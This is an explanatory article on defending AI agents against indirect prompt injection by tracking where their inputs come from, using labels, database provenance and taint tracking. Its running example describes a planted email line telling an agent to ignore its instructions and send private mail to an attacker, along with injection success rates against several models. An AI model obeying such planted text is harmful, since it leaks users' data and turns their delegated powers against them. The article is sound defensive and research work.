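# Tracking where an AI agent's inputs come from, to stop prompt injection and to audit its actions

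## How agents take in untrusted text, and what a label on it could do

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop: the model requests an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Agents answer email, search the web and edit code, and in most of that work they read things that somebody other than their user wrote. This gives outsiders a way in. Anyone who can place a sentence in an email, a web page, a shared file or an issue on a public code repository can try to steer an agent with it. Security researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection. (In a direct injection the attacker types to the model. Here the attacker only leaves text where an agent will find it.)

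One family of defences records where each piece of text came from (its provenance) and keeps that record attached as the agent works. The record might let ordinary software stop an agent from acting on text from an untrusted source, and might help an investigator work out later why the agent acted as it did. Both ideas predate language models. Database researchers have long recorded which rows a query result derives from, and security engineers have marked hostile input and followed the mark through a program. Provenance is harder to track in agents because of how they take in text.

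### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model of the agent loop. A run starts with a system message, which contains the developer's general instructions, and a user message, which contains the task. The program sends both to the model, along with a description of the available tools (functions such as `read_emails` or `send_message`) and their parameters. The model returns a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The sequence is either a plain-language reply or a tool call, which is a request to run one of the functions with particular arguments. The program can tell which it is from the sequence's structure.

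The model itself runs nothing. When it requests a call, the program executes the call (or refuses to) and appends the result to the conversation as a new message. Then the program sends the whole conversation to the model again, and this repeats until the model produces a final reply. In the paper's notation, lightly simplified, the model is a function

$$\mathcal{M} : Msg^* \times \mathcal{F}^* \to \text{ToolCall} \mid \text{Assistant}$$

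from a list of messages and a list of tools to either a tool call or a reply. A tool is a function

$$f : \mathcal{D} \times str^* \to \mathcal{D} \times str$$

that takes the current state of some outside data (a mailbox, a calendar) and some text arguments, and returns a possibly changed state and more text.

The problem starts with that final $str$, because whatever a tool fetches reaches the model as a string. The message containing the string has the role "tool", which identifies only the channel. A mailbox tool that fetches ten emails from ten senders puts them all in one message with one role. The result usually has separate fields for sender, subject and body, but the model receives these as text too.

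Before each query, the program joins the entire conversation into a single prompt string. The markers that separate the roles are tokens like any others, and the model computes its next token from all of them together. No step in the computation separates the tokens the model may treat as instructions from those it may use only as information. A programmer can send a database a command and a customer's input through separate slots, and the database will never execute the input as a command, but a language model takes everything through one slot. Developers do train models to rank system and user messages above tool results. This helps, but it produces only a tendency, and an attacker can search for wording that defeats it. Developers also can't simply stop fetched text from influencing the model's output, because a summary of some emails has to depend on the emails.

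### An email about Project X

Costa and colleagues illustrate the danger with a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails on the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails comes from an outsider and contains a line telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an address the attacker controls.

Suppose the mailbox tool returns twelve emails. The model's next prompt contains the system message, the user's request and all twelve emails, including the planted line. The model should then output a `send_message` call with the manager's address and a summary, but if the injection works, the call contains the attacker's address and somebody's private mail instead. The program has little basis for distinguishing the two calls, since both name the same function with valid arguments and the user has permission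 to make either.

The attacker needs little access. The threat model in Costa and colleagues assumes that the user, the system message, the tool descriptions and the model are all trustworthy, and that the attacker cannot see what passes between the program and the model. The attacker can only tamper with data that a tool will fetch, and observe the effects of certain calls, such as an email arriving. The aim may be theft, misuse of the powers the user has delegated, or running up costs by sending the agent through needless steps and expensive tools.

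The attack also scales well. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises any of them. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its published account of how it tested the model, describes a nearly identical inbox attack.

### How often injections succeed

Most prompt injection attempts fail against the best current models. Anthropic's system card includes results from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan built a benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from those competitions, choosing attacks that had worked across several models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten, and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the chance was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust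 model from any other developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. The comparison is a little rough, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's standard blocking classifiers on and, as far as Anthropic knows, tested the rest through their public interfaces, with whatever safeguards those include.

Tests with fixed attacks overstate how well a defence works, though, because a real attacker can adapt. Gray Swan therefore also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each of them. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts and at least once in 38 of the scenarios. Anthropic then added probes, which are detectors that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. With the probes on, the attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts, but still at least once in 36 scenarios.

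These conditions are harsh, since an outsider writing to a stranger's inbox cannot rehearse on the exact task the agent will be doing. Every success counted in the 56.87% came after a separate classifier, which screens for cybersecurity content, had handed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Customers get the same handover, so the figure measures the product as a whole more than the newest model in it.

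OpenAI's tests suggest that agents are more vulnerable to indirect attacks than to direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's August figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that the agent processed. Neither company's percentages measure how often attacks succeed against agents in ordinary use, which depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try.

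Even if any single hostile email is very unlikely to work, an attacker with time to practise may still find one that does. Better training and detectors lower the success rate of attacks. Labels are meant to provide a different kind of protection, a rule that holds whatever the model outputs.

### Sources, sinks and labels

In security engineering, a source is a point where possibly hostile data enters a system, and a sink is an action that could do harm if that data reached it. In the Project X run, the source is `read_emails` and the sink is `send_message`. A tool can be both. For example, a web search brings in text that anyone may have written, and it can also leak private data, because the site that receives the query may log it.

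A label is a tag that the program attaches to data at the source and keeps with it. It can record the data's integrity (how far it can be trusted) and its confidentiality (who may read it). The simplest integrity label has two values, trusted and untrusted. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. For example, a colleague's progress report might be labeled trusted and readable by all staff, while an outsider's email might be labeled untrusted and readable by all staff and the sender.

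When the program combines data, it also combines the labels, using an operation called a join. The resulting label is as restrictive as the inputs together require. Joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted. For reader lists, the join is the intersection. If $\{A, B, C\}$ may read one email and $\{B, C, D\}$ may read another, only $\{B, C\}$ may read a summary of both. In the example, a summary of the colleague's report and the outsider's email is untrusted and readable by staff.

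The label has to be based on data the tool gets independently of the message text, such as the sender that the mail server recorded, and never on the text itself. An untrusted email stays untrusted even if its body says it is trustworthy. Costa and colleagues let a tool put one label on its whole result or a separate label on each field. With separate labels, the arrival time, which the server wrote, can have a different label from the body, which the sender wrote.

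A policy engine, which is ordinary code outside the model, can then check each tool call before it runs. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules for it. The confidentiality rule lets the agent send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The integrity rule lets the agent take a consequential action only if the call and its arguments are trusted.

The confidentiality rule stops the theft in the example because the attacker is not permitted to read the user's private mail. But the attacker can still hijack the agent. A cleverer email could make the agent send the manager a false summary, which the rule would allow because the manager is entitled to read it.

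The integrity rule stops the hijacking, but in its plain form it also stops the user's task. The program cannot tell which words in the prompt led the model to request a call, so it gives the model's output the joined label of everything in the prompt. Once the prompt includes the outsider's email, the legitimate call to send the manager a summary is as untrusted as the attacker's. Costa and colleagues work through an almost identical task, summarising three emails and sending the result as a chat message, and find that a simple agent cannot do it within the rule. A company could loosen the rule by treating only mail to external addresses as consequential, but this would let a false summary reach the manager as easily as a correct one. Much of the work on labelling agents aims to stop hijacking without blocking the user's task.

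### Blocking an action and explaining it

The policy engine blocks a call after the model requests it and before the program executes it. To do this, it needs a label on the call and on each argument, a rule that covers the tool, and a place in the loop that no model output can bypass. A crude label such as "something untrusted is in the prompt" is enough to refuse the attacker's call. But every untrusted input needs a label. If one tool returns unlabeled results and the program treats them as trusted, hostile text from that tool gets past every rule that depends on the label.

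Suppose instead that the private mail did go out, and a week later somebody in the company wants to know why. The label "untrusted" is now almost useless, because half the mailbox may carry it. The investigator needs to tell individual messages apart and to know the exact text the model received, the order of the calls and results, and the versions of the model and tools. These records must be kept after the run ends, in storage the agent cannot alter. Speed hardly matters here, and it would be useful to learn even that the fourth email probably caused the call, whereas a blocking rule that is only probably right offers little more than a good detector.

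Joining labels makes an investigation harder. Once the labels on twelve emails are joined into a single "untrusted", an investigator can't tell from the result which email made it untrusted. A richer integrity label can list everyone who may have contributed to a text, and joining such labels takes the union of their lists, so no names are lost. But the list would still include all twelve senders, because any of them could have influenced the call. Finding out which email did influence it takes further work, such as removing one email and rerunning the step. Model outputs vary from run to run, so a single rerun is weak evidence.

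### Origin, truth and authority

An origin label records who may have written a text, but people may take the word "trusted" to mean that the text is accurate. The colleague's report may give the wrong delivery date, and the agent will pass the error to the manager even though every check passes. A supplier's email, labelled untrusted, may contain the only correct date in the mailbox. An agent that left all untrusted material out of the summary would be safer but less useful. Labels also don't prevent the model's own mistakes. As Costa and colleagues note, models misread what users want and make unnecessary calls even when all the data is trusted, and the consequences can resemble those of an attack. The recorded origin can also mislead, because if a thief sends a message using the colleague's password, the mail server will correctly record that it came from the colleague's account.

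The colleague may be honest and accurate and still have no authority to make the user's agent forward the user's mail. In the Project X run, the agent's only reason to send anything is the user's request. But users can pass authority on, as in another of the paper's examples, where the user asks the agent to complete the tasks due today in their to-do app. A tool fetches the entries, but the user has asked the agent to treat them as instructions, so a rule that fetched text may never direct the agent would block the request. If other people can add entries to the list, the policy engine can use a label on each entry to identify who wrote it. The label doesn't record what the user meant by the request, which determines whether that person's entries count as instructions.

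## What database provenance can express about an agent's action

A joined label on a tool call doesn't show which email shaped the call, which argument it shaped, or whether the agent would have made the same call without it. Database researchers have exact definitions for questions like these about the rows a query returns. Some of these definitions apply to agents, but they fail for the model itself, and how they fail explains why labels on model output have to be so coarse.

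### Where, why and how

A relational database stores rows in tables. A query is a short program that picks out rows, matches rows from different tables and drops unneeded columns. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the main ideas with a small travel portal. One table holds agencies and their phone numbers, and another holds the tours they offer. BayTours has one row in the agency table ($t_1$) and two rows for boat trips in the tour table ($t_5$ and $t_6$). A query for agencies with boat trips returns BayTours and its phone number, 415-1200.

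Where-provenance is the set of cells from which the query copied a value. For the phone number, that is the phone cell of $t_1$.

The why-provenance of a row in a query's answer is a collection of witnesses, each a set of stored rows that is enough to put that row in the answer. BayTours has two, $\{t_1, t_5\}$ and $\{t_1, t_6\}$. Lineage, an older notion, merges them into $\{t_1, t_5, t_6\}$, which hides that either boat trip would have been enough. Adding an irrelevant row to a witness gives another witness, so a row can have an enormous number of them in a large database. The formal definition therefore keeps only a small basis, which a program can compute from the query and the data.

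How-provenance is an expression that records how the query combined rows. For BayTours it is $t_1 \cdot t_5 + t_1 \cdot t_6$, where multiplication means that the query used the rows together and addition separates alternative combinations.

The phone number appears in the answer only because BayTours runs a boat trip, but no part of it was copied from either boat trip's row. Cheney and colleagues prove that where-provenance is always contained in why-provenance, meaning that if a query copied a value, the source cell belongs to a row in some witness. The converse is false, so someone who looks only at where a value was copied from can miss an input that determined whether it appeared at all.

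### The same questions about the Project X call

Suppose the agent in the Project X run looks up the manager's address in the company directory before it sends the summary. The correct `send_message` call then has two arguments, an address and a summary.

Where-provenance separates the correct call from the hijacked one quite well, because the address comes from the directory in the correct call and from the body of the outsider's email in the hijacked one. But the attacker could write "send this to the contractor" instead, if the contractor is in the directory and the attacker can read the contractor's mail. The address would then come from a trusted source, even though the outsider's email determined which entry the agent picked, much as the boat trips determined which phone number the query returned. The summary is even harder to trace, because where-provenance covers copied values and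 a model that rewords twelve emails copies very little.

Why-provenance would give the sets of inputs, called witnesses, that are each enough for the call. If two colleagues report the same delivery date, a summary with that date has two witnesses. Both include the user's request and the directory entry, but each includes a different colleague's report. Every witness for the hijacked call includes the outsider's email, because the agent would not have made the call without it.

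Let $u$ be the user's request, $d$ the directory entry, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the two reports. The how-provenance of the correct call would be something like $u \cdot d \cdot (r_1 + r_2)$, which doesn't include the outsider's email. A policy engine that had this expression could let the manager's summary through and stop the theft without the overblocking that a joined label causes, but the expression is hard to get.

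### Calculating with provenance

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, noticed that several database techniques annotate rows and calculate with the annotations in the same way, though the annotations differ. An annotation may be a true-or-false condition, a count of duplicates, or an event with a probability. In each technique, a query combines annotations one way when it needs both rows and another way when either row is enough. *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Green and Tannen) calls these the joint and alternative uses of data.

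The common structure is a commutative semiring. This is a set $K$ with two operations, $+$ for alternatives and $\cdot$ for joint use, and two special elements, $0$ for a row that is absent and $1$ for a row that is present without conditions. Both operations are associative and commutative, multiplication distributes over addition, and $0 \cdot a = 0$. Programmers expect certain standard rearrangements of a query to leave its answer unchanged. Green and colleagues show that these rearrangements are valid on annotated tables if and only if the annotations form a commutative semiring.

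Take an accounts database with three records. The supplier's record $x$ contains its bank account, staff entered the purchase order $y$, and the invoice $z$ arrived by email. A query returns the bank account of every supplier that has a purchase order or an invoice. The provenance of the account number is

$$x \cdot y + x \cdot z$$

Anyone can now replace the letters with values and the operations with suitable ones, and get answers to quite different questions.

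| Question | Values of $x$, $y$, $z$ | Joint use | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the account still in the answer if staff delete the order? | true, false, true | and | or | true |
| How far can the company trust it? | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | minimum | maximum | 0.8 |
| Who may read it? | {A, B, C}, {A, B}, {B, C} | intersection | union | {A, B, C} |

The trust calculation is $\max(\min(0.9, 0.8), \min(0.9, 0.2)) = \max(0.8, 0.2) = 0.8$. A result that combines several inputs is as trustworthy as the weakest of them, and a result with alternative derivations is as trustworthy as the best of them. If staff cancel the purchase order, $y$ becomes 0 and the trust drops to 0.2, since only the emailed invoice still backs the payment. The access calculation is $(\{A,B,C\} \cap \{A,B\}) \cup (\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C\}) = \{A,B,C\}$, so all three people can read the result. Person A isn't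 allowed to read the invoice, but could run the same query on the supplier's record and the purchase order and get the same account number.

The algebra doesn't supply the scores, and taking the minimum is a policy choice. A company worried about errors piling up might multiply the scores instead, which would give a lower figure for any result that needs several records.

Green and colleagues' central theorem makes the method practical. Let $\bar{R}$ be a table in which each row's annotation is just its own name, and let $v$ assign a value to each name. For any query $q$ in the class they cover,

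$$q(R) = \mathrm{Eval}_v(q(\bar{R}))$$

A program can compute the polynomial once and evaluate it later in any semiring. If an auditor discovers a year later that someone had tampered with the supplier's record, the auditor can lower $x$ and recalculate without rerunning the query.

The polynomial also holds more information than a list of contributors. In Green and colleagues' example, two rows of an answer have the provenance $2r^2 + rs$ and $2s^2 + rs$. Both rows have the same contributors, $r$ and $s$, but the query can produce the first row from $r$ alone and the second from $s$ alone. If $r$ has a trust of 0.9 and $s$ has 0.2, the first row gets a value of 0.9 and the second gets 0.2.

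### What joining labels leaves out

Joining labels also evaluates the polynomial, but crudely, because it uses the same operation for joint use and for alternatives. A label that lists possible contributors takes the union in both cases. (Cheney and colleagues add a separate value for an absent row, because an empty list could otherwise mean either "no contributors" or "no such row".) An integrity label takes the minimum in both cases. For $x \cdot y + x \cdot z$, taking the minimum throughout gives the account number a trust of 0.2 instead of 0.8, and intersecting all the reader lists leaves only B.

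Joining labels and evaluating the polynomial give the same result on a single product such as $x \cdot z$, so they differ only in how they treat the plus sign. A running program often handles only one of the products. Suppose it looks for a purchase order, finds one and stops without reading the invoice. The joined label then has a trust of 0.8. If the program looks for invoices first, the label has a trust of 0.2, even though the account number is the same and the purchase order is in the database. Taint tracking, which marks untrusted data and passes the mark to everything derived from it, follows only the path the program took, while the polynomial also includes the paths it could have taken.

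This makes joined labels sensitive to how somebody wrote the program. Cheney and colleagues give a query that lists the rows of a table, and a clumsier version that lists each row for which some row with the same first value exists. Every row matches itself, so the two always return the same answer. For a row $t$ that shares its first value with another row $t'$, the simple query gives the provenance $t$ and the clumsy one gives $t^2 + t \cdot t'$. If $t$ has a trust of 0.9 and $t'$ has 0.2, both expressions evaluate to 0.9 under the maximum and minimum rule, but a joined label falls from 0.9 to 0.2 because the clumsy query touched a row it didn't need. A theorem in Green and colleagues implies that the maximum and minimum rule gives the same trust for any two equivalent queries built from selecting, matching and merging rows.

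Agents often read things they don't need. If an agent fetches twelve emails when one report would have answered the question, the labels on its output reflect everything it read, as they would for a clumsy database query. This is partly useful for security, since the attacker's text really was in the prompt. Ignoring the emails because the report would have been enough assumes that both routes lead to the same action. In a database, alternative derivations of a row must give the same result, because different results would appear as different rows. With a model, someone would have to check that the agent would have taken the same action after reading only the report.

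### Recording a run as a graph

The database definitions start from a query, but a graph is a more natural record of a series of events involving people, programs and files. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium, is a widely adopted format for such graphs. It has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an email. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and may be a person, an organisation or running software. The AI agent is therefore only one of several PROV agents in the Project X run, so "responsible party" is a safer term here.

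In this graph, the run begins with the mailbox call, an activity that uses the mailbox and generates a tool result containing twelve emails. The graph attributes each email to its sender. A second activity, the model query, uses the system message, the user's request and the tool result, and generates a request to call `send_message`. A third activity, sending the message, uses that request and generates the message that arrives in the manager's inbox. The AI agent is associated with all three activities and acts on behalf of the user. Under W3C's definition of delegation, the user keeps some responsibility for the outcome. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard with node types for prompts, model calls and responses.

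Because an entity has fixed aspects, a thing that changes becomes a new entity. In W3C's example, somebody drives a car from Boston to Cambridge, and the graph can treat the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge as two entities connected by the drive. Similarly, a notes file that the agent rewrites five times becomes a chain of versions, and an investigator can tell which version the agent read before it acted.

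The graph for the hijacked run is almost the same. The model query used the same twelve emails and generated a `send_message` request, and the AI agent still acted on behalf of the user. Only the contents of the request and the final recipient differ. The outsider appears in both graphs only as the sender of one email.

To tell the runs apart, the record would need another kind of edge, which PROV calls a derivation. It links an entity to an earlier one that affected it. Under the W3C standard, using one thing while making another doesn't establish a derivation. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting wouldn't normally count as derived from that paint. The standard requires some influence and leaves it to whoever keeps the record to determine whether there was any. A logging program can easily record that the model query used the outsider's email, but that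 doesn't show whether the email influenced the output, which is what the investigator wants to know.

### Why a model call defeats the calculation

A database program can answer such questions because a definition fixes what each query operation does to every possible table. The program can therefore work out the provenance from the query and the data. When a query matches two rows, the result depends on both. In the lineage definitions that Cheney and colleagues review, a total depends on every row in its group. If a query returns the rows of one table that don't occur in another, each returned row depends on the whole of the other table, since any row there might have excluded it.

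A model call has no comparable definition. The model's weights specify a computation, but tracing dependencies through the arithmetic only links the output to the whole prompt.

The safe default is to assume that every input contributed, and contributed jointly. For a system message $s$, a user request $u$ and twelve emails, the provenance of whatever the model outputs is then

$$s \cdot u \cdot e_1 \cdot e_2 \cdots e_{12}$$

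Under the trust evaluation, this default takes the score of the least trusted email, and under the access evaluation it intersects all the reader lists. The result is the joined label that Costa and colleagues give to a model's output. Because the expression no longer contains a plus sign, the semiring adds no information beyond that label. The default includes every contributor that was in the prompt, but also every email there that made no difference to the output.

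Witnesses also become uncertain when a model takes the place of a query. A query gives the same answer every time, so a researcher can confirm a witness by running the query on those rows alone. A model that receives only the user's request, the directory entry and one report might make the same call in nine runs out of ten, so those inputs are enough to produce the call only with some probability.

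The database definitions also don't cover omissions, because they explain only rows that are in the answer. Lineage, as Cheney and colleagues define it, is undefined for a row that is missing. Green and colleagues' polynomials cover queries in which an additional record can add rows to the answer but never remove any. An additional email, however, can easily remove something from a summary. If the outsider writes that the agent should leave out the delay, and it does, the damage is a sentence missing from the summary.

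Cheney and colleagues also distinguish between eager and lazy provenance. An eager system carries annotations along while the query runs. This takes extra time and storage, but the record survives even if the source data disappears. A lazy system computes provenance only on request, working backwards from the source, the answer and the query. This adds no overhead to the original run, but the source data must still exist. Labels on agents have to be eager, because a policy engine must decide whether to allow a call before it goes out. An investigator can take the lazy approach, but there is no query to analyze, so they can only experiment by rerunning the agent.

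Provenance is still exact in the parts of a run that ordinary code carries out. The directory lookup is a query, and so is a filter that selects this week's emails by the date the server recorded. If the program copies the address from the lookup into the `send_message` call without the model retyping it, the address's where-provenance is certain. The database methods therefore apply to an agent to the extent that its designers keep the model out of the handling of data.

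### Influence and support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, distinguishes between influence and support, which database provenance treats as one. An input influences an action if it helped bring the action about, and supports the action if it is a good reason for it. A tool result can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

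In a database, at least for the simple queries above, whatever causes a row to appear in the answer also justifies its appearing, as the boat trip did for BayTours. This is because the query defines what counts as a reason for including a row, and the database applies only that test. In an agent's run, the closest equivalent to the query is the user's request, but it is in ordinary language, and nothing forces the model to act on it alone. The outsider's planted line influences the hijacked call without justifying it. The colleague's report, in turn, may fully support the delivery date in the summary without having influenced it, if the model took the date from the outsider's email.

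Wang and colleagues define nine relations between the items in a run and group them by the evidence needed to establish each one. A program can log that the agent used an input or generated an output. To establish that an action depended on an input, somebody generally has to replay the run with the input changed, or track the flow of information during the run. To establish that evidence supports a claim, a person or a model has to compare the two and make a judgement. More detailed logs of use and generation don't establish dependence or support. For example, a log can show that the agent fetched a web page and later sent an email without showing whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise a team building an auditable agent to log individual steps, and to put its remaining resources into the ability to replay runs and a careful procedure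 for judging support.

They rank the agent's own account as the weakest evidence. An agent that cites the colleague's report for the delivery date has declared a link between them. That link may be false, either because the report doesn't contain the date or because the model didn't use the report.

A policy engine with a rule about influence, such as the plain integrity rule, blocks the manager's summary, while a rule about support could allow it, because the user asked for a summary to go to the manager and the address matches the directory. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) builds a check based on support. It would also catch the version of the attack that uses the contractor's address, since nothing in the user's request supports writing to the contractor. Ordinary code can compare an address with a directory entry, but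 it can't judge whether a summary is faithful to twelve emails. That judgment requires a person or another language model, and the outsider's email can contain instructions aimed at that model too.

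## What taint tracking can guarantee in an agent loop

Taint tracking checks whether untrusted text could have reached an action. Ordinary code can do this from the labels, without understanding the text. It doesn't check whether the action is well supported, which is a harder question. The technique and some of the results about its limits are about fifty years old.

### Ordering the labels

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), gave labels the mathematical structure that Costa and colleagues use for agents. In this structure, $A \sqsubseteq B$ means that information labelled $A$ may flow to a place labelled $B$. Denning argues that this relation must be a partial order, which means it has three properties. Information may always flow to a place with its own label. If $A$ may flow to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, then $A$ may flow to $C$, because otherwise a program could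 do in two steps what the rules forbid in one. If $A$ and $B$ may each flow to the other, they are the same label.

The order is "partial" because some labels are unrelated. In a system with medical and financial records, medical information may flow into a file marked for both kinds, but not into a file marked only for financial records. Financial information likewise may not flow into a file marked only for medical records, so neither label is above the other.

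The join $A \sqcup B$ is the lowest label that both $A$ and $B$ may flow to. It follows that

$$A \sqcup B \sqsubseteq C \quad \text{exactly when} \quad A \sqsubseteq C \ \text{ and } \ B \sqsubseteq C$$

A program therefore needs to keep only the join of its inputs' labels, not a record of which inputs it combined. Every later check will give the same result as checking each input separately. A set of labels with such an order and join, plus a matching operation for the highest label below two others, is a lattice.

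The simplest lattices have two levels, with public $\sqsubseteq$ secret for confidentiality and trusted $\sqsubseteq$ untrusted for integrity. Trusted is the lower level because the order tracks restrictions, and only trusted data may go anywhere. When labels are lists of readers, data labelled $S$ may flow to a place labelled $R$ if everyone in $R$ is also in $S$, and the join is the intersection described earlier. Costa and colleagues pair an integrity label with a confidentiality label and join each part separately. In the Project X run, the colleague's report is (trusted, staff), the outsider's email is (untrusted, staff and sender), and their join is (untrusted, staff).

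Denning was writing about secrecy, which means keeping information from flowing to the wrong destinations. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, credit Kenneth Biba with observing that integrity is the reverse problem of keeping information from flowing in from the wrong sources. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, apply two of Biba's 1977 rules to agents. A process that reads data below its own integrity level drops to the level of that data, and no process may write to anything above its level. A model that reads an untrusted email therefore becomes untrusted and can no longer authorise a consequential action.

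Biba's report already describes a practical problem with this version of the rules. A process's level can only fall, so a process that reads one low-integrity file can lose access it needs for its work until it is restarted. An agent that opens the outsider's email has the same problem.

### Influence without copying

Denning also distinguished explicit from implicit flows of information. In an explicit flow, a program copies data or computes something from it. In an implicit flow, the data determines which statements run. Suppose $b$ is nonzero and a program runs "if $a = 0$, set $b$ to 0". The assignment doesn't use the value of $a$, but anyone who looks at $b$ afterwards can tell whether $a$ was 0, even if the assignment never ran.

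A program that attaches labels as it runs can catch some implicit flows. It keeps a label for its current position, which is the join of everything that decided how it got there, and adds that label to whatever it writes. But it can't label a write that never happens. Denning illustrates this with a small program by J. S. Fenton, given here with clearer names:

```
c = false
b = false
if not secret: c = true
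if not c:      b = true
```

If the secret is true, the first test fails, so `c` stays false and keeps its public label. The second test succeeds and sets `b` to true, and `b` stays public because that test used only public data. If the secret is false, `c` becomes true and secret, the second test fails, and `b` stays false and public. Either way, `b` equals the secret but has a public label.

Sabelfeld and Myers explain that confidentiality is a property of all the runs a program could have, but a monitor observes only one of them. Because it can't examine both branches in advance, as a compiler can, it must never lower the position label once it has risen. Labels then keep rising until results are too restricted for their intended use, which is known as label creep. For this reason, Sabelfeld and Myers considered labelling at run time too restrictive to be generally useful, and preferred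 to check programs before they run. This mostly can't be done for agents, because the important branches are inside the model, where there is no source code to check.

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) instead ignores implicit flows. It is a modified version of Android that labels private data where apps obtain it, for example from the location receiver or the address book. The labels follow the data through program variables, files and messages between apps. When labelled data reaches the network, the phone logs the type of data, the app that sent it and its destination.

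Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps on TaintDroid, which flagged 105 connections that carried private data. They judged 37 of these clearly legitimate. Fifteen of the apps sent the user's location to advertising servers. Tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by 14% (a later version of the paper reports 32%), but users of ordinary apps would hardly have noticed a delay.

So taint tracking can be useful without covering every flow, at least against app makers who aren't trying to evade it. Enck and colleagues acknowledge that a truly malicious app could leak data through implicit flows. They also ran into runaway labels. One of their sources was the subscriber number on the SIM card, part of which identifies the country and the network. Android uses those codes whenever it sends certain other data, so harmless messages picked up the label too, and they had to switch that source off.

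### Labels in the agent loop

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies this kind of tracking to agents. It splits the agent's program into a planner and a planning loop. The planner receives the latest message and selects the next action, which is to query the model, call a tool, or finish with a reply. The planning loop carries out the action and updates the labels.

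The model's reply gets the joined label of its whole prompt, as before, and the policy engine checks each tool call. If a call passes, the loop runs the tool and labels the result:

$$\ell_{\text{result}} = \ell_f \ \sqcup \ \bigsqcup_{i} \ell_{a_i} \ \sqcup \bigsqcup_{x \in R(f)} \tau(x)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the label on the choice of tool $f$, $\ell_{a_i}$ is the label on its $i$-th argument, $R(f)$ is the set of stored items that the tool may read, and $\tau(x)$ is the label on item $x$. Everything the tool may write gets the same label as the result. If the agent saves notes on the outsider's email in a file, the file becomes untrusted, and any later step that reads it is labeled untrusted too.

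In the Project X run, the system message and the user's request start out labeled (trusted, everyone). The model's request to call `read_emails` depends only on those two messages and the trusted tool descriptions, so it has the same label and is allowed. The result's label is the join of the labels of all twelve emails, (untrusted, staff), and the conversation has that label from then on. The model now requests `send_message` with the manager's address and a summary. The tool choice and both arguments are labeled (untrusted, staff). The address gets this label even though it was in the user's request, because the model retyped it after reading the emails. The confidentiality rule would allow the call, since the manager is on the staff, but the integrity rule blocks it. If the injection succeeds and the model requests a message to the attacker instead, both rules block the call.

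A developer can enforce either rule alone. Under the integrity rule alone, the agent may send data to people who aren't on the data's reader list, provided no untrusted text has entered the conversation. Costa and colleagues argue that such a disclosure can be assumed intentional. For example, a user who asks the agent to forward a private contract to a new lawyer has decided to let another person read it, which security researchers call declassification.

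### Keeping the planner away from the emails

The agent can complete the user's task if the planner never receives the emails. FIDES stores a tool result in a variable whenever adding the result to the conversation would raise the conversation's label. The model receives only the variable's name, such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass as an argument in later calls. The program substitutes the real text and its label just before each call.

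Taken literally, this rule also hides the colleague's report, because a staff-only text is more restricted than a conversation everyone may read. In their tests, Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted text and relied on the policy check to keep secrets.

A model still has to read the emails to summarise them. FIDES uses a quarantined model for this, which has no tools and returns its answer in another variable. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of work in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern". The planner calls the quarantined model to summarise `#read_emails_0`, receives the name `#query_llm_0`, and calls `send_message` with the manager's address and that name. The following comparison shows the labels in the two versions of the run.

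| Item | Agent that reads the emails | Agent that uses variables |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | trusted, everyone | trusted, everyone |
| Result of `read_emails` | untrusted, staff | untrusted, staff |
| Conversation afterwards | untrusted, staff | trusted, everyone |
| Choice of `send_message` | untrusted, staff | trusted, everyone |
| Manager's address | untrusted, staff | trusted, everyone |
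| Summary | untrusted, staff | untrusted, staff |

A policy can require a trusted tool choice and a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body. The agent can then send the summary, and the planted line can't change who receives it. But the planted line still reaches the quarantined model and may cause it to write a false or empty summary. Requiring a trusted body too would prevent this, but it would also block the task.

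Variables alone are enough only for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks. A task is data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final reply solve it whatever the data turns out to be:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} \left( [\![t]\!]\, d \right)_{|\neg \text{Query}} \neq \varnothing$$

In this formula, $[\![t]\!]\,d$ is the set of action sequences that solve task $t$ when the stored data is $d$, and the subscript means that queries to the model don't count as actions. Sending the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, and so is summarising them first, if the quarantined model counts as a tool. Creating a calendar event if the emails contain a meeting request is data-dependent, because the right calls depend on the emails' contents.

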